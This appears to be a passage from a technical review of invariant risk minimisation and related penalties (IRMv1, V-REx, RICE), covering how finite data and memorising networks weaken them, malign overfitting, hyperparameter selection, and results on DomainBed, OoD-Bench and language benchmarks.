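An information bottleneck encourages a model to keep only the information about the input that it needs to predict the label. Wang and colleagues describe two proposals, from 2021 and 2022, that do this by adding the variance of the features to the ERM or IRM objective. This could counter IRM's tendency to use every feature that passes its invariance test.

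In the case with two spurious dimensions, such a penalty would encourage the model to drop z_c or p·z. But the variance of a feature does not show whether its relation to the label will change, so the penalty could remove the wrong one. In the 2023 experiments, subspace recovery also raised the worst-group accuracy of networks trained with an information bottleneck, which suggests that these networks still relied partly on spurious features.

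## Finite data and flexible models

Most of the results so far assume that the risks and their derivatives are known exactly. In practice, these quantities are averages over a finite sample, and sampling noise can make an invariant predictor appear to violate the constraint. A flexible model can also fit the sample so closely that the penalty disappears even if the model relies on spurious features.

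### Noise breaks exact invariance

Kamath and colleagues show the effect of noise with the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST task and three training environments. The shape bit is wrong 25% of the time in all three, and the colour bit is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Scalar IRM selects the correct predictor, 0.5 times the shape bit. To imitate sampling noise, they then change the shape bit's error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the colour bit's to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%. With these rates, scalar IRM selects the constant zero.

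These changes are no larger than ordinary sampling error, since an error rate of 25% has a standard error of half a percentage point with 7,500 examples per environment. But the best weight on the shape bit is now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments, so no single weight satisfies the constraint in all of them. Using colour as well does not help, and only the zero predictor satisfies all three constraints. In a real sample the proportion of positive labels would also vary, so full IRM would usually have no feasible predictor.

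IRMv1 is less sensitive to the noise because it allows small violations of invariance. For small λ, its solution is almost the same with and without the noise. As λ increases, the solution for the noisy environments abruptly switches to zero. Among predictors that share the problem's symmetry, this happens at a λ of roughly 10,000.

The right λ therefore depends on the amount of data. As λ grows on a fixed sample, IRMv1 approaches the useless solution of scalar IRM on that sample. Increasing the sample size with λ fixed eliminates the noise but leaves the bias from a finite λ. Kamath and colleagues suggest that increasing both at a suitable rate may recover the solution of scalar IRM for unlimited data, but they do not give a rate.

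In the two-bit problem with n examples per environment, sampling error in the derivatives is of order 1/√n, so the correct predictor's penalty is of order λ/n. It is therefore enough for λ to grow without limit but more slowly than n, for example in proportion to √n. This argument relies on the model having only four possible inputs, so it fails for a network that can treat every training image separately.

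### How much data IRM needs

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how many examples ERM and IRM need. Its version of IRM minimises the training risk over models whose average squared derivative is at most ε. The main results assume a finite set of H candidate models, with the loss bounded by L and its derivative with respect to w bounded by L′. The table gives sample sizes that suffice with probability 1 − δ, where ν is the acceptable excess risk.

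| Type of shift | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs changes | (8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ) | The larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2/δ) |
| Spurious features depend on the label or share a hidden cause with it | No number is enough | (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2H/δ) |

When only the mix of inputs changes, both methods approach the same predictor. The second IRM term does not depend on H, the set of models, so when H is large the two methods need almost the same amount of data.

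In the second row, ERM converges to a predictor that uses the spurious features, even with more data. IRM comes within a distance √ε of the correct weights. Halving that distance means dividing ε by four, which requires 16 times as many examples. The result covers linear and polynomial relationships. For a polynomial of degree p, the number of environments must grow like the pth power of the number of inputs. The result assumes that every candidate model has weights of at least a minimum size, which excludes the zero predictor that caused the problem above.

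The experiments compared ERM and IRM on four versions of Colored MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. The two methods performed similarly on the first version, where only the distribution of inputs changed. IRM had a much lower test error on the second, which was the original task. In the third, colour depended on the noise that flips the labels instead of on the labels themselves. IRM's error there was 45%, only slightly better than chance, and ERM's was 70%. The fourth version combined the second and third, and IRM again did much better than ERM.

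The IRM bound in the second row cannot apply to models that are able to memorise their training data. If a set of models can fit every possible assignment of two labels to n examples, it has at least 2ⁿ members, so log H is at least 0.69n. The bound then requires

n > 11n L′⁴/ε²,

which is possible only if ε is more than 3.3L′². But the squared derivative never exceeds L′², so a tolerance that large would admit every model.

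### When the model fits every label

Large networks can often fit every training example with almost no loss, including examples with wrong labels. This is known as interpolation. To see its effect on the penalties, take labels of −1 and +1 and logistic loss, and let m_i = y_iΦ(x_i) be the margin of example i, which is large when the model is confidently right. In an environment with n examples, the training risk and its derivative at w = 1 are

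R_e = (1/n) Σ_i log(1 + e^(−m_i)),

∇_w R_e = −(1/n) Σ_i m_i/(1 + e^(m_i)).

If every margin is at least M, with M ≥ 2, then

R_e ≤ e^(−M), |∇_w R_e|² ≤ M²e^(−2M), and Var(R_1, …, R_m) ≤ e^(−2M)/4.

All three bounds shrink exponentially as M grows, and none depends on which features the model uses. With M = 15 and the λ of about 91,000 from the original Colored MNIST experiment, the IRMv1 penalty adds less than 0.000002 per environment to the objective.

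On Colored MNIST, a network could label images by colour and memorise the 7,500 training images that this rule mislabels, or label them by digit and memorise 12,500 exceptions. Both networks would have almost no loss or penalty, but the colour rule leaves fewer images to memorise. The near-zero penalty explains why Krueger and colleagues found that the V-REx penalty had little effect once the network had begun to memorise.

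In the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one speaker argues that if some invariant predictor makes no errors in any environment, it makes sense to look for invariance by looking for a model with no training errors. The argument is persuasive if the labels contain no noise and the model makes no errors on the whole distribution of each environment. It does not apply to a model that achieves zero error only by memorising a sample.

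The IRMv1 penalty can also be small without a perfect fit. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove that if the total training risk is at most r, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Kr, where K limits how fast the derivative can change with w. The bound holds because the risk cannot be negative, and a steep slope would soon take a risk near zero below zero unless the slope changed quickly. The bound also applies to exact risks, not just training averages, so a spurious feature that predicts the label almost perfectly in every training environment also produces a small penalty.

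Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring the derivative for each example before averaging. They give extra weight to the environment with the largest average and can give the others negative weight, as in the extrapolation behind V-REx. They report better accuracy than other IRM variants. But if a network has fitted every label, the derivative for each example is close to zero, so this penalty vanishes too. Squaring each derivative also penalises unavoidable label noise. In the linear example, the squared derivatives sum to 2,000 for the correct predictor, X1, and 264 for X2 alone.

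### Memorising the transformed copies

A network can also satisfy RICE's penalty on output changes by memorising the training data. With n training examples and K transformations, a network that memorises all n(K + 1) images can give each original and its transformed copies the same confident, correct output. The training loss is then close to zero and the penalty is exactly zero, whatever the network does with new images. This fails only if two originals with different labels share a transformed copy.

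Drawing new random transformations at every step makes this harder, because the network cannot rely on a fixed list of copies. But the penalty still applies only to transformed versions of the training images. A network could learn to recognise each training digit in any colour and still use colour to classify digits it has not seen.

This failure is easier to detect than the corresponding one in IRMv1 or V-REx, because RICE's penalty does not involve the label. A user can compute the penalty on any new images, and could train on unlabelled ones. Networks also do not always memorise when they can. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with rotated images, the penalty greatly improved accuracy on test images.

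### Malign overfitting

When the penalty vanishes, training could still find a model that fits every label and ignores the spurious features. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that, for some simple linear problems, no method can reliably find such a model. The title plays on "benign overfitting", the observation that models which fit noisy training data perfectly often still predict well on new data from the same source.

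In their problem, the input x is a vector with d entries. Given the label y, which is −1 or +1, its mean is

yμ_c + yθμ_s,

and each entry has independent Gaussian noise. The core direction μ_c is equally useful everywhere. The strength θ of the spurious direction μ_s depends on the environment. It is 1 in the first training environment and lower in the second, for example 0. The robust error of a classifier is its highest error rate over all values of θ from −1 to 1.

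The theorem holds for any sample sizes above 65 per environment. It says that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d for which the following are all true, each with a probability of at least 99%:

- A two-stage method finds a linear classifier whose robust error is below any chosen level.
- A simple average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that fits every training label.
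- Any method whose classifier fits every training label with at least a chosen margin has a robust error of 50% or more.

The margin here is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example, relative to the typical size of an input. It can be arbitrarily small, provided it is fixed before d and the signal strengths are chosen.

The proof depends on what fitting an example requires in very high dimensions. The learner does not know the directions μ_c and μ_s, so the only useful part of its weight vector w is a combination of the training inputs,

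w = Σ_i β_i y_i x_i.

The noise in different examples points in almost perpendicular directions, so classifying example i correctly with some margin depends mainly on its own coefficient, β_i, being positive. If θ is 0 in the second environment, the weight w gives to the spurious direction is proportional to the sum of the β_i in the first environment. Fitting the examples forces this sum to be positive, so w cannot ignore the spurious direction. If the spurious signal is also sufficiently stronger than the core signal, w depends on it so much that reversing it (θ = −1) makes the classifier wrong at least half the time.

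An invariant classifier pointing along μ_c fits every label in this problem. But the data do not distinguish it from the other classifiers that fit equally well or better, so no method can reliably select it.

The theorem shows that there are problems on which interpolating models fail, not that they always fail. Its proof uses a dimension at least on the order of the square of the number of examples. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, although Wald and colleagues expect similar results for nonlinear ones. They also exclude invariances that a user can specify through data augmentation, which is the kind RICE uses.

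Wald and colleagues add a small penalty on the size of the weights to IRMv1 and let that penalty shrink to zero. They prove that if a linear classifier can fit all the labels, the IRMv1 solution then approaches the one with the largest possible margin. IRMv1 therefore tends not to select a classifier with a very small margin, which could in principle have let it avoid the theorem.

The simulations used 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and several other methods had better robust accuracy than ERM. As the dimension rose beyond about 100, these methods all began to fit the training data perfectly, and their advantage over ERM shrank. In the highest dimensions, IRMv1 gave almost the same results as ERM.

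### Imposing invariance on separate data

The two-stage method avoids this problem by applying the invariance condition to a model too small to memorise anything:

1. Split each environment's data in half. Use the first half to train a separate classifier for each environment, with weights w_1 and w_2. These may fit their training data perfectly.
2. Use the second half to choose just two numbers, v_1 and v_2, and predict with v_1w_1 + v_2w_2. Choose them for accuracy, subject to an invariance constraint.

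The constraint in the theorem requires the average output for positive examples to be the same in both environments. With unlimited data, this gives v_1θ_1 + v_2θ_2 = 0, so the spurious parts of the two classifiers cancel. If θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, v_1 = 0 and the method discards the first classifier. In the simulations, a version with the V-REx penalty in the second stage kept its robust accuracy as the dimension increased.

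Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds, using features from a fixed, pre-trained network. They varied the number of features from 50 to 2,500, and an ordinary classifier began to fit every training label at about 1,000. The penalty was meant to equalise how often the classifier missed waterbirds on land and water backgrounds. Adding it to the ordinary classifier narrowed the gap below 1,000 features but had no effect above that. The two-stage version narrowed the gap by an average of 20% regardless of the number of features. It used all the training data in both stages, so its success came from the small second stage, not from separate data.

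Other work limits the model itself. *RELand* (2023), which estimates landmine risk, reports that IRM overfits in large networks and describes two earlier remedies. One prunes the network to find an invariant part, and the other learns a mask that filters out spurious features. *RELand* instead starts with a compact network that has a single feature mask.

Recent results with pre-trained language models are consistent with this. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) kept the language model DistilBERT fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 output features. The classifier had at most 3,072 weights and the training sets had at least 70,000 texts, so it could not realistically have memorised them.

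The experiments used three kinds of spurious feature: words inserted depending on the label, words inserted depending on a hidden cause of the label, and features made spurious by selecting texts in which they tended to match the label. Each feature was more reliable in one training environment than in the other, and its relation to the label was reversed in the test set. IRMv1 had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and feature type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, its accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM's.

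These are favourable conditions, because Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments to expose the spurious feature. They kept DistilBERT fixed so that ERM and IRMv1 would differ only in their objectives. The experiment therefore shows that IRMv1 can work on top of a large pre-trained network, but not that it would have failed if they had trained the whole network.

There is less evidence for models that generate text. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that nobody had adapted IRM, V-REx or related methods to text generation with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. V-REx did harm in the language-model experiments by Wang and colleagues, but for a different reason, the negative weight on the reliably marked questions.

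### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Unlimited data would prevent a model from memorising individual examples, but a flexible model could still treat the whole region around the training data as a special case. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a predictor in their Gaussian model. The invariant features z_c behave the same way in every environment, while the mean of the d_s spurious features z_s changes between environments. The observed input can now be any function of these features that loses no information, and the learned representation Φ can be nonlinear.

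Suppose the spurious features have unit variance and mean yμ_e in environment e. In high dimensions, nearly all the points of such a distribution lie at a distance of about √d_s from its mean. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball of radius √(c·d_s), with c slightly or moderately above 1, around μ_e and −μ_e for each training environment. They then define the predictor as follows:

- If z_s is inside any of the balls, ignore it and predict from z_c, as the best invariant predictor does.
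- If z_s is outside all of them, predict from both z_c and z_s, as ERM does.

The share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_s·min(c − 1, (c − 1)²)/8).

With c = 2 and 100 spurious dimensions, the probability p that an example falls outside the balls is about 4 in a million, so we would expect one such example in about 270,000. With 200 dimensions, p is about 1 in 70 billion.

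Inside the balls the predictor is exactly invariant, so only the rare points outside contribute to the derivatives. The derivatives are therefore roughly proportional to p, and the IRMv1 penalty is roughly proportional to λp². Using z_s outside the balls usually lowers the loss there, which reduces the average loss by an amount roughly proportional to p. When p is small enough, this reduction exceeds the penalty, and the objective is lower for this predictor than for the invariant one. Raising λ would prevent this only if λ grew exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions.

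In a new environment whose mean is far from the training means, almost all the data fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. More precisely, suppose the new mean is at least (√c + k)√d_s away from every μ_e and every −μ_e. With m training environments, the predictor then matches ERM on all but a fraction q of the data, where

q = (2m/(k√π)) exp(−k²).

For two training environments and k = 2, q is about 2%.

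The error rate exceeds 97.5% − q under two further conditions. First, ERM's weights on the spurious features must work reasonably well in every training environment. Second, the new environment must reverse the spurious relationship strongly enough to outweigh the invariant features. This requires the new mean to be a sign-reversed combination of the training means, large enough to put ERM's average output at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A Gaussian variable is more than two standard deviations above its mean only about 2.3% of the time, so ERM is wrong on more than 97.5% of the data.

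To meet these conditions, the new environment must be both reversed and far from the training data. Exactly reversing a training environment is not enough, because the reversed environment's positive examples would be centred on −μ_e, inside the ball for the original environment's negative examples, where the predictor ignores the spurious features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM, V-REx and similar methods do not fundamentally improve on ERM unless the training environments nearly cover the possible environments. Their theorem supports the narrower conclusion that a small penalty does not guarantee invariance far from the training data. It shows that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists, but not that training would find it. Gradient descent might instead find a simpler function that ignores the spurious features everywhere.

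The theorem also does not apply to Colored MNIST. Every digit appears in both colours in the training environments, so reversing the colours creates no new kind of input on which the predictor could follow a different rule.

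## How the penalties score against plain training

Early papers on changing environments used different networks, tuning and dataset versions, so any of these differences could have explained a method's lead over ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore compared nine methods, including ERM and IRM, under the same conditions. Its software, DomainBed, became a standard benchmark for domain generalisation.

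### DomainBed

The first release had seven image datasets. Four were mentioned above: Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita, which uses Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees. Office-Home has 65 classes of object and DomainNet has 345, both in several styles, such as clip art and photographs.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. For each hidden environment, they trained every method 20 times with randomly drawn settings. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

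Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a strong ERM baseline, which beat the best published results on all four datasets where they made the comparison. For the photographs and drawings, they started from ResNet-50, a large network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and trained it on randomly cropped, flipped, recoloured and sometimes greyscale images. They describe such augmentation as a way of removing features, so this baseline already uses some of the knowledge that RICE puts into its penalty.

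The benchmark's first release did not include V-REx. Krueger and colleagues later ran it on the four datasets that needed the least compute and took the ERM and IRM scores from the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the hidden environments, with standard errors. Settings were chosen by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
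|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 66.6 ± 1.0 |
| V-REx | 52.1 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 85.8 ± 0.6 | 66.7 ± 0.5 |

Both penalised methods scored within 1.3 points of ERM on each of the four datasets. Over all seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. Most of that gap came from DomainNet, where ERM scored 41.2% and IRM 35.7%. On the other six, the average gap was 0.2 points.

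IRM's hyperparameter search was harder than ERM's, even though both had the same number of runs. ERM's search covered only ordinary settings such as the learning rate, while IRM's also covered the length of the warm-up and λ, which was drawn from a range between 0.1 and 100,000.

### Choosing λ without test data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing among the runs:

- **Held-out training data:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on unused examples from the training environments.
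- **Leave one environment out:** train with one of the training environments missing, test on it, and repeat for each. Choose the settings with the best average, then retrain on all the training environments.
- **Test data:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on examples from the hidden environment.

On Colored MNIST, the rule affected accuracy far more than the method did. The columns give accuracy when the environment with 10%, 20% or 90% colour swaps is hidden.

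| Rule | ERM, 10% | ERM, 20% | ERM, 90% | IRM, 10% | IRM, 20% | IRM, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 |
| Leave one environment out | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Test data | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

With the 90% environment hidden, the first rule chose IRM networks that were 10.1% accurate there. The third rule chose networks that were 65.2% accurate from the same sets of 20 runs. IRM had therefore learned to mostly ignore colour in some runs. The first rule rejected those runs because a network that follows colour is right on 85% of the held-out training examples, while one that follows the digit can be right on at most 75%.

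The same thing will happen with any spurious feature that helps in all the training environments. ERM minimises the average loss in those environments. With plenty of data, the loss on held-out examples from them measures the same quantity, so choosing λ by held-out loss means choosing λ = 0. A positive λ can score better only by chance or because the penalty reduces overfitting or helps the optimiser.

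Leaving one environment out for validation also fails on Colored MNIST, although it seems closer to the real goal. The dataset has only two training environments, so only one remains for training. The V-REx penalty is then always zero, and the IRM penalty can't be compared across environments. If colours are swapped in 10% of images in one environment and 20% in the other, this selection rule still favours models that use colour.

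The rule fails differently when one of the two is the 90% environment. Suppose the other has 20% swaps. A network that learns colour from one environment is only 10% or 20% accurate on the other, which is worse than guessing. The rule therefore tends to select settings under which the network learns very little, which probably explains the scores just under 50% in the table.

Using test data avoids these problems but changes the task, which was to prepare for an environment with no available data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test environment and did not consider the results a valid benchmark. Anyone with labelled examples from that environment could also train on them. In Colored MNIST, a model trained this way could reach 90% accuracy by reversing the link between colour and label seen in the training environments, while an invariant predictor is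 limited to 75%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. Krueger and colleagues suggested tuning on a different dataset, where all the environments are available, but this works only if the two datasets need similar settings. Wald and colleagues' calibration rule, described earlier, would require the user to guess a minimum accuracy.

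### Two scores for V-REx

V-REx scored 68.7% on Colored MNIST in its first experiments and 52.1% on DomainBed. The two figures measure different things:

| | First experiments | DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden environment | 90% swaps only | Each of the three in turn, then averaged |
| Choice of settings | Tuned on test data | Held-out training data |
| V-REx accuracy | 68.7% | 52.1% |

Two of the three DomainBed tests are easy because the training data includes the reversed environment. When the environment with 10% swaps is held out for testing, colour agrees with the label in 80% of examples from one training environment and 10% from the other, or 45% overall. When the environment with 20% swaps is held out instead, the overall figure is 50%. Colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data, so ERM learns the digit without a penalty.

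Only the third test requires a method to reject a feature that helps throughout training. ERM's 52.0% is the average of its scores on the three tests, 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. If V-REx also scored about 73% on the two easy tests, its average of 52.1% means it scored about 10% on the hard one. The 68.7% should therefore probably be compared with that 10%. The choice of settings most likely explains the difference, although the networks also differed.

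### Reversed correlations and new styles

Colored MNIST is unusual among the seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in the other six, changing the environment changes the images but probably not how they relate to the labels. For example, a sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but both show a dog, and the features that indicate a dog in photographs need not indicate a cat in sketches.

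*OoD-Bench* (2021) turns this distinction into two measurements. Let p and q be the distributions in the training and test environments, and let z stand for the features that do not determine the label. Some values of z occur in only one of the two environments (call this set S), and others occur in both (call this set T). The measurements are

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

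Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. The texture of pencil strokes adds to diversity shift because it never occurs in photographs. In Colored MNIST, red and green are equally common in every environment, so colour adds no diversity shift. Colour is swapped in 15% of the pooled training data and 90% of the test data, so the probability of each label given a colour changes by 0.75, which is the correlation shift due to colour.

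*OoD-Bench* estimated both shifts for existing datasets and found that most have mainly one kind. It then compared methods on each group, again with 20 random settings and three repeats. It used a smaller network, ResNet-18, for every dataset except Colored MNIST. The datasets also include Camelyon17 (tissue images), CelebA (celebrity photographs) and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles).

| Dataset | Main shift | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
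|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Office-Home | Diversity | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Terra Incognita | Diversity | 42.6 | 42.0 | 40.7 |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | 29.9 | 60.2 | 56.3 |
| CelebA | Correlation | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| NICO | Correlation | 72.1 | 73.3 | 71.5 |

A null result on the first four datasets is weak evidence about whether a penalty removes spurious features, because a feature that predicts the label equally well in photographs, art and cartoons passes IRM's test even if it is missing from sketches. Such results still show that the penalties do not reliably improve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, and IRM's score on DomainNet shows that they can lower it.

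Where a correlation reverses, a null result is evidence against the procedure as a whole, which includes the penalty, the training and the choice of λ. Using test data to choose settings helps to identify which part failed. On DomainBed's Colored MNIST, the choice of λ was at fault. *OoD-Bench* also used test data to choose settings for CelebA, and IRM still scored 1.8 points below ERM. The cause there must be something else, perhaps training environments that differ too little or the penalty itself. On NICO, the differences are smaller than the standard errors.

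Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that ERM wins many benchmarks because the test data contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. A sign of this is that models that are more accurate on the training environments are also more accurate on the test environment. The relation is reversed on the original Colored MNIST, where ERM had higher training accuracy than IRMv1 but far lower test accuracy. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that, for a benchmark to be suitable, the spurious correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak at test time.

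An average can hide such failures even when the dataset includes them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for mixed collections of test examples. DomainBed's 52% on Colored MNIST similarly averages two good scores and a very bad one, so it looks like guessing.

### Batch size and the choice of test environment

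A single test environment, even a reversed one, can also mislead. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* trained networks on the usual two Colored MNIST environments and tested them on 19, with colour-swap rates from 5% to 95%. It reports the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst environments. A network that used only colour would average 50% with a gap of 90 points, and one that used only the digit would average 75% with no gap. Both numbers are needed because a network with a constant output would also have almost no gap.

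ERM averaged 49.2% with a gap of 90.7 points, almost exactly the result of using colour alone. IRMv1 averaged 67.1% with a gap of 3.4 points, and V-REx 67.4% with a gap of 3.8.

The ranking of methods depended on the test environment. With 90% swaps, the game version of IRM came first, Fishr second and IRMv1 last. Fishr penalises differences between environments in the variance of the gradients. With fewer than 40% swaps, the order was reversed. The game version's accuracy varied by 8.8 points across the 19 environments, so its lead on the usual test was partly due to the choice of test.

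Batch size changed the ranking too. Most experiments on Colored MNIST had followed Arjovsky and colleagues in using all the training images at every step. Reducing the batch from 50,000 images to about 1,000 raised the average accuracy of seven IRM variants from 67.0% to 68.4% and narrowed the spread between the best and worst from 2.5 points to 1.1. More than half of the apparent difference between methods had therefore come from batch size, which is not part of any of the methods. IRMv1's gap fell to 2.0 points and V-REx's to 1.7.

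*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* then compared the methods on other datasets, using ResNet-18 and small batches. The first two datasets in the table are artificial: one pairs objects with colours, and the other pairs small photographs with handwritten digits. BLOC-IRM, the paper's own method, trains a classifier for each environment, averages the classifiers, and penalises the gradient of each environment's risk at the averaged classifier.

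| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 41.1 | 64.4 | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| Photographs with digits | 40.4 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| CelebA | 72.4 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 70.3 |

The penalties raised accuracy by more than 20 points over plain training on datasets built with a strong spurious feature, and by almost nothing elsewhere. Even BLOC-IRM beat ERM by only 0.4 points on both PACS and VLCS. On Colored MNIST, nearly all the variants lost accuracy when the network was wider than the usual 390 units, as the earlier results on interpolation would suggest.

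### Image benchmarks since 2025

Newer variants have not changed this pattern. In Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments, IRMv1 reached 64.7% accuracy on Colored MNIST and 74.3% on a version with clothing images, compared with 30.9% and 28.4% for ERM. The two methods were much closer on PACS, where ERM scored 76.7% and IRMv1 75.5%, and on VLCS, where ERM scored 57.7% and IRMv1 58.4%. The better of Yoshida and Slavakis's two new penalties raised IRMv1's average over the four datasets from 68.2% to 69.3%, but it still scored below ERM on PACS.

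*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM, an information bottleneck method, and the same bottleneck with the IRM penalty added. On Office-Home, ERM scored 67.1%, the bottleneck alone 65.6%, and the bottleneck with the IRM penalty 58.1%. On Terra Incognita, the scores were 49.0%, 50.3% and 42.8%. Adding the penalty to the bottleneck lowered the score by 7.5 points on both datasets. However, the combined method's inventors had reported 54.1% on Terra Incognita, 11 points more than the rerun. Because two tests of the same method differed so much, neither figure is good evidence of the penalty's own effect.

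Some recent tables reuse earlier scores for the older methods instead of reporting new tests. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints the PACS scores for ERM and IRM from a 2021 edition of DomainBed, the same figures that appeared in the comparison with RICE.

Larger pre-trained models raise every score. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) gives average accuracies of 70.3% for CLIP without further training, 74.3% after training with ERM and 75.8% with IRM. IRM's lead of 1.5 points over ERM is small compared with the 70.3% that CLIP reaches without further training. It is also unclear how much the test environments differ from CLIP's training data, a huge collection of web images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites evidence that such collections already contain images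 from the supposedly unseen environments, so the usual tests may overstate robustness. The same doubt applies to DomainBed's ResNet-50, because the benchmark's definition of the task does not address pre-trained weights, as *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out.

### Tests on language

Results on text also depend on how the environments are made. Grunenwald and colleagues summarise tests by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when the experimenters made a known bias more common in one environment than in the other. The gain also depended on the amount of data and the strength of the bias, according to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026).

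In the 2026 experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, IRMv1 beat ERM on nine combinations of dataset and spurious feature. The experiments used environments of the second kind and also varied the share of wrong labels. On book reviews with words inserted according to the label, raising that share from zero to 25% cut ERM's test accuracy from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRMv1's accuracy with λ = 100 stayed close to 67%. Label noise weakens the genuine signal, so ERM relies more on the inserted words, but the noise does not make those words more stable between environments.

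Two further points affect how reliable these results are. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the reversed test data. They tried four values from 50 to 125, and the choice among them seldom mattered much, but if they had selected on held-out training data, they would have chosen ERM in all nine combinations. The results for words inserted according to a hidden cause are inconsistent. IRMv1 did better than ERM in all three main comparisons, but in the tuning runs ERM did better than every IRMv1 setting, for all three datasets and all four levels of label noise. They nevertheless write that IRMv1 always did better. The tuning runs averaged over two strengths of the spurious correlation, which may partly explain the disagreement.

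A more realistic test used biographies labelled with profession and gender. Grunenwald and colleagues took pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and sampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. They then reversed the association in the test data. Over ten pairs, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRMv1. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where gender is the easier clue. For attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

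The association in the biographies occurs naturally, but the experimenters chose its strength in each environment. In another test, they inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The table gives accuracy on the original test reviews and on copies with an inserted name that matches or conflicts with the label.

| Method | Original review | Name agrees | Name disagrees |
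|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRMv1 relied much less on the names but lost 4.3 points on reviews without them. Across all test reviews, ERM scored 73.9%, IRMv1 with λ = 10 scored 74.5%, and IRMv1 with λ = 100 scored 70.4%. Choosing λ by overall accuracy, even on test data, would therefore favour the weaker penalty, although the stronger one did more to stop the model from using the names.
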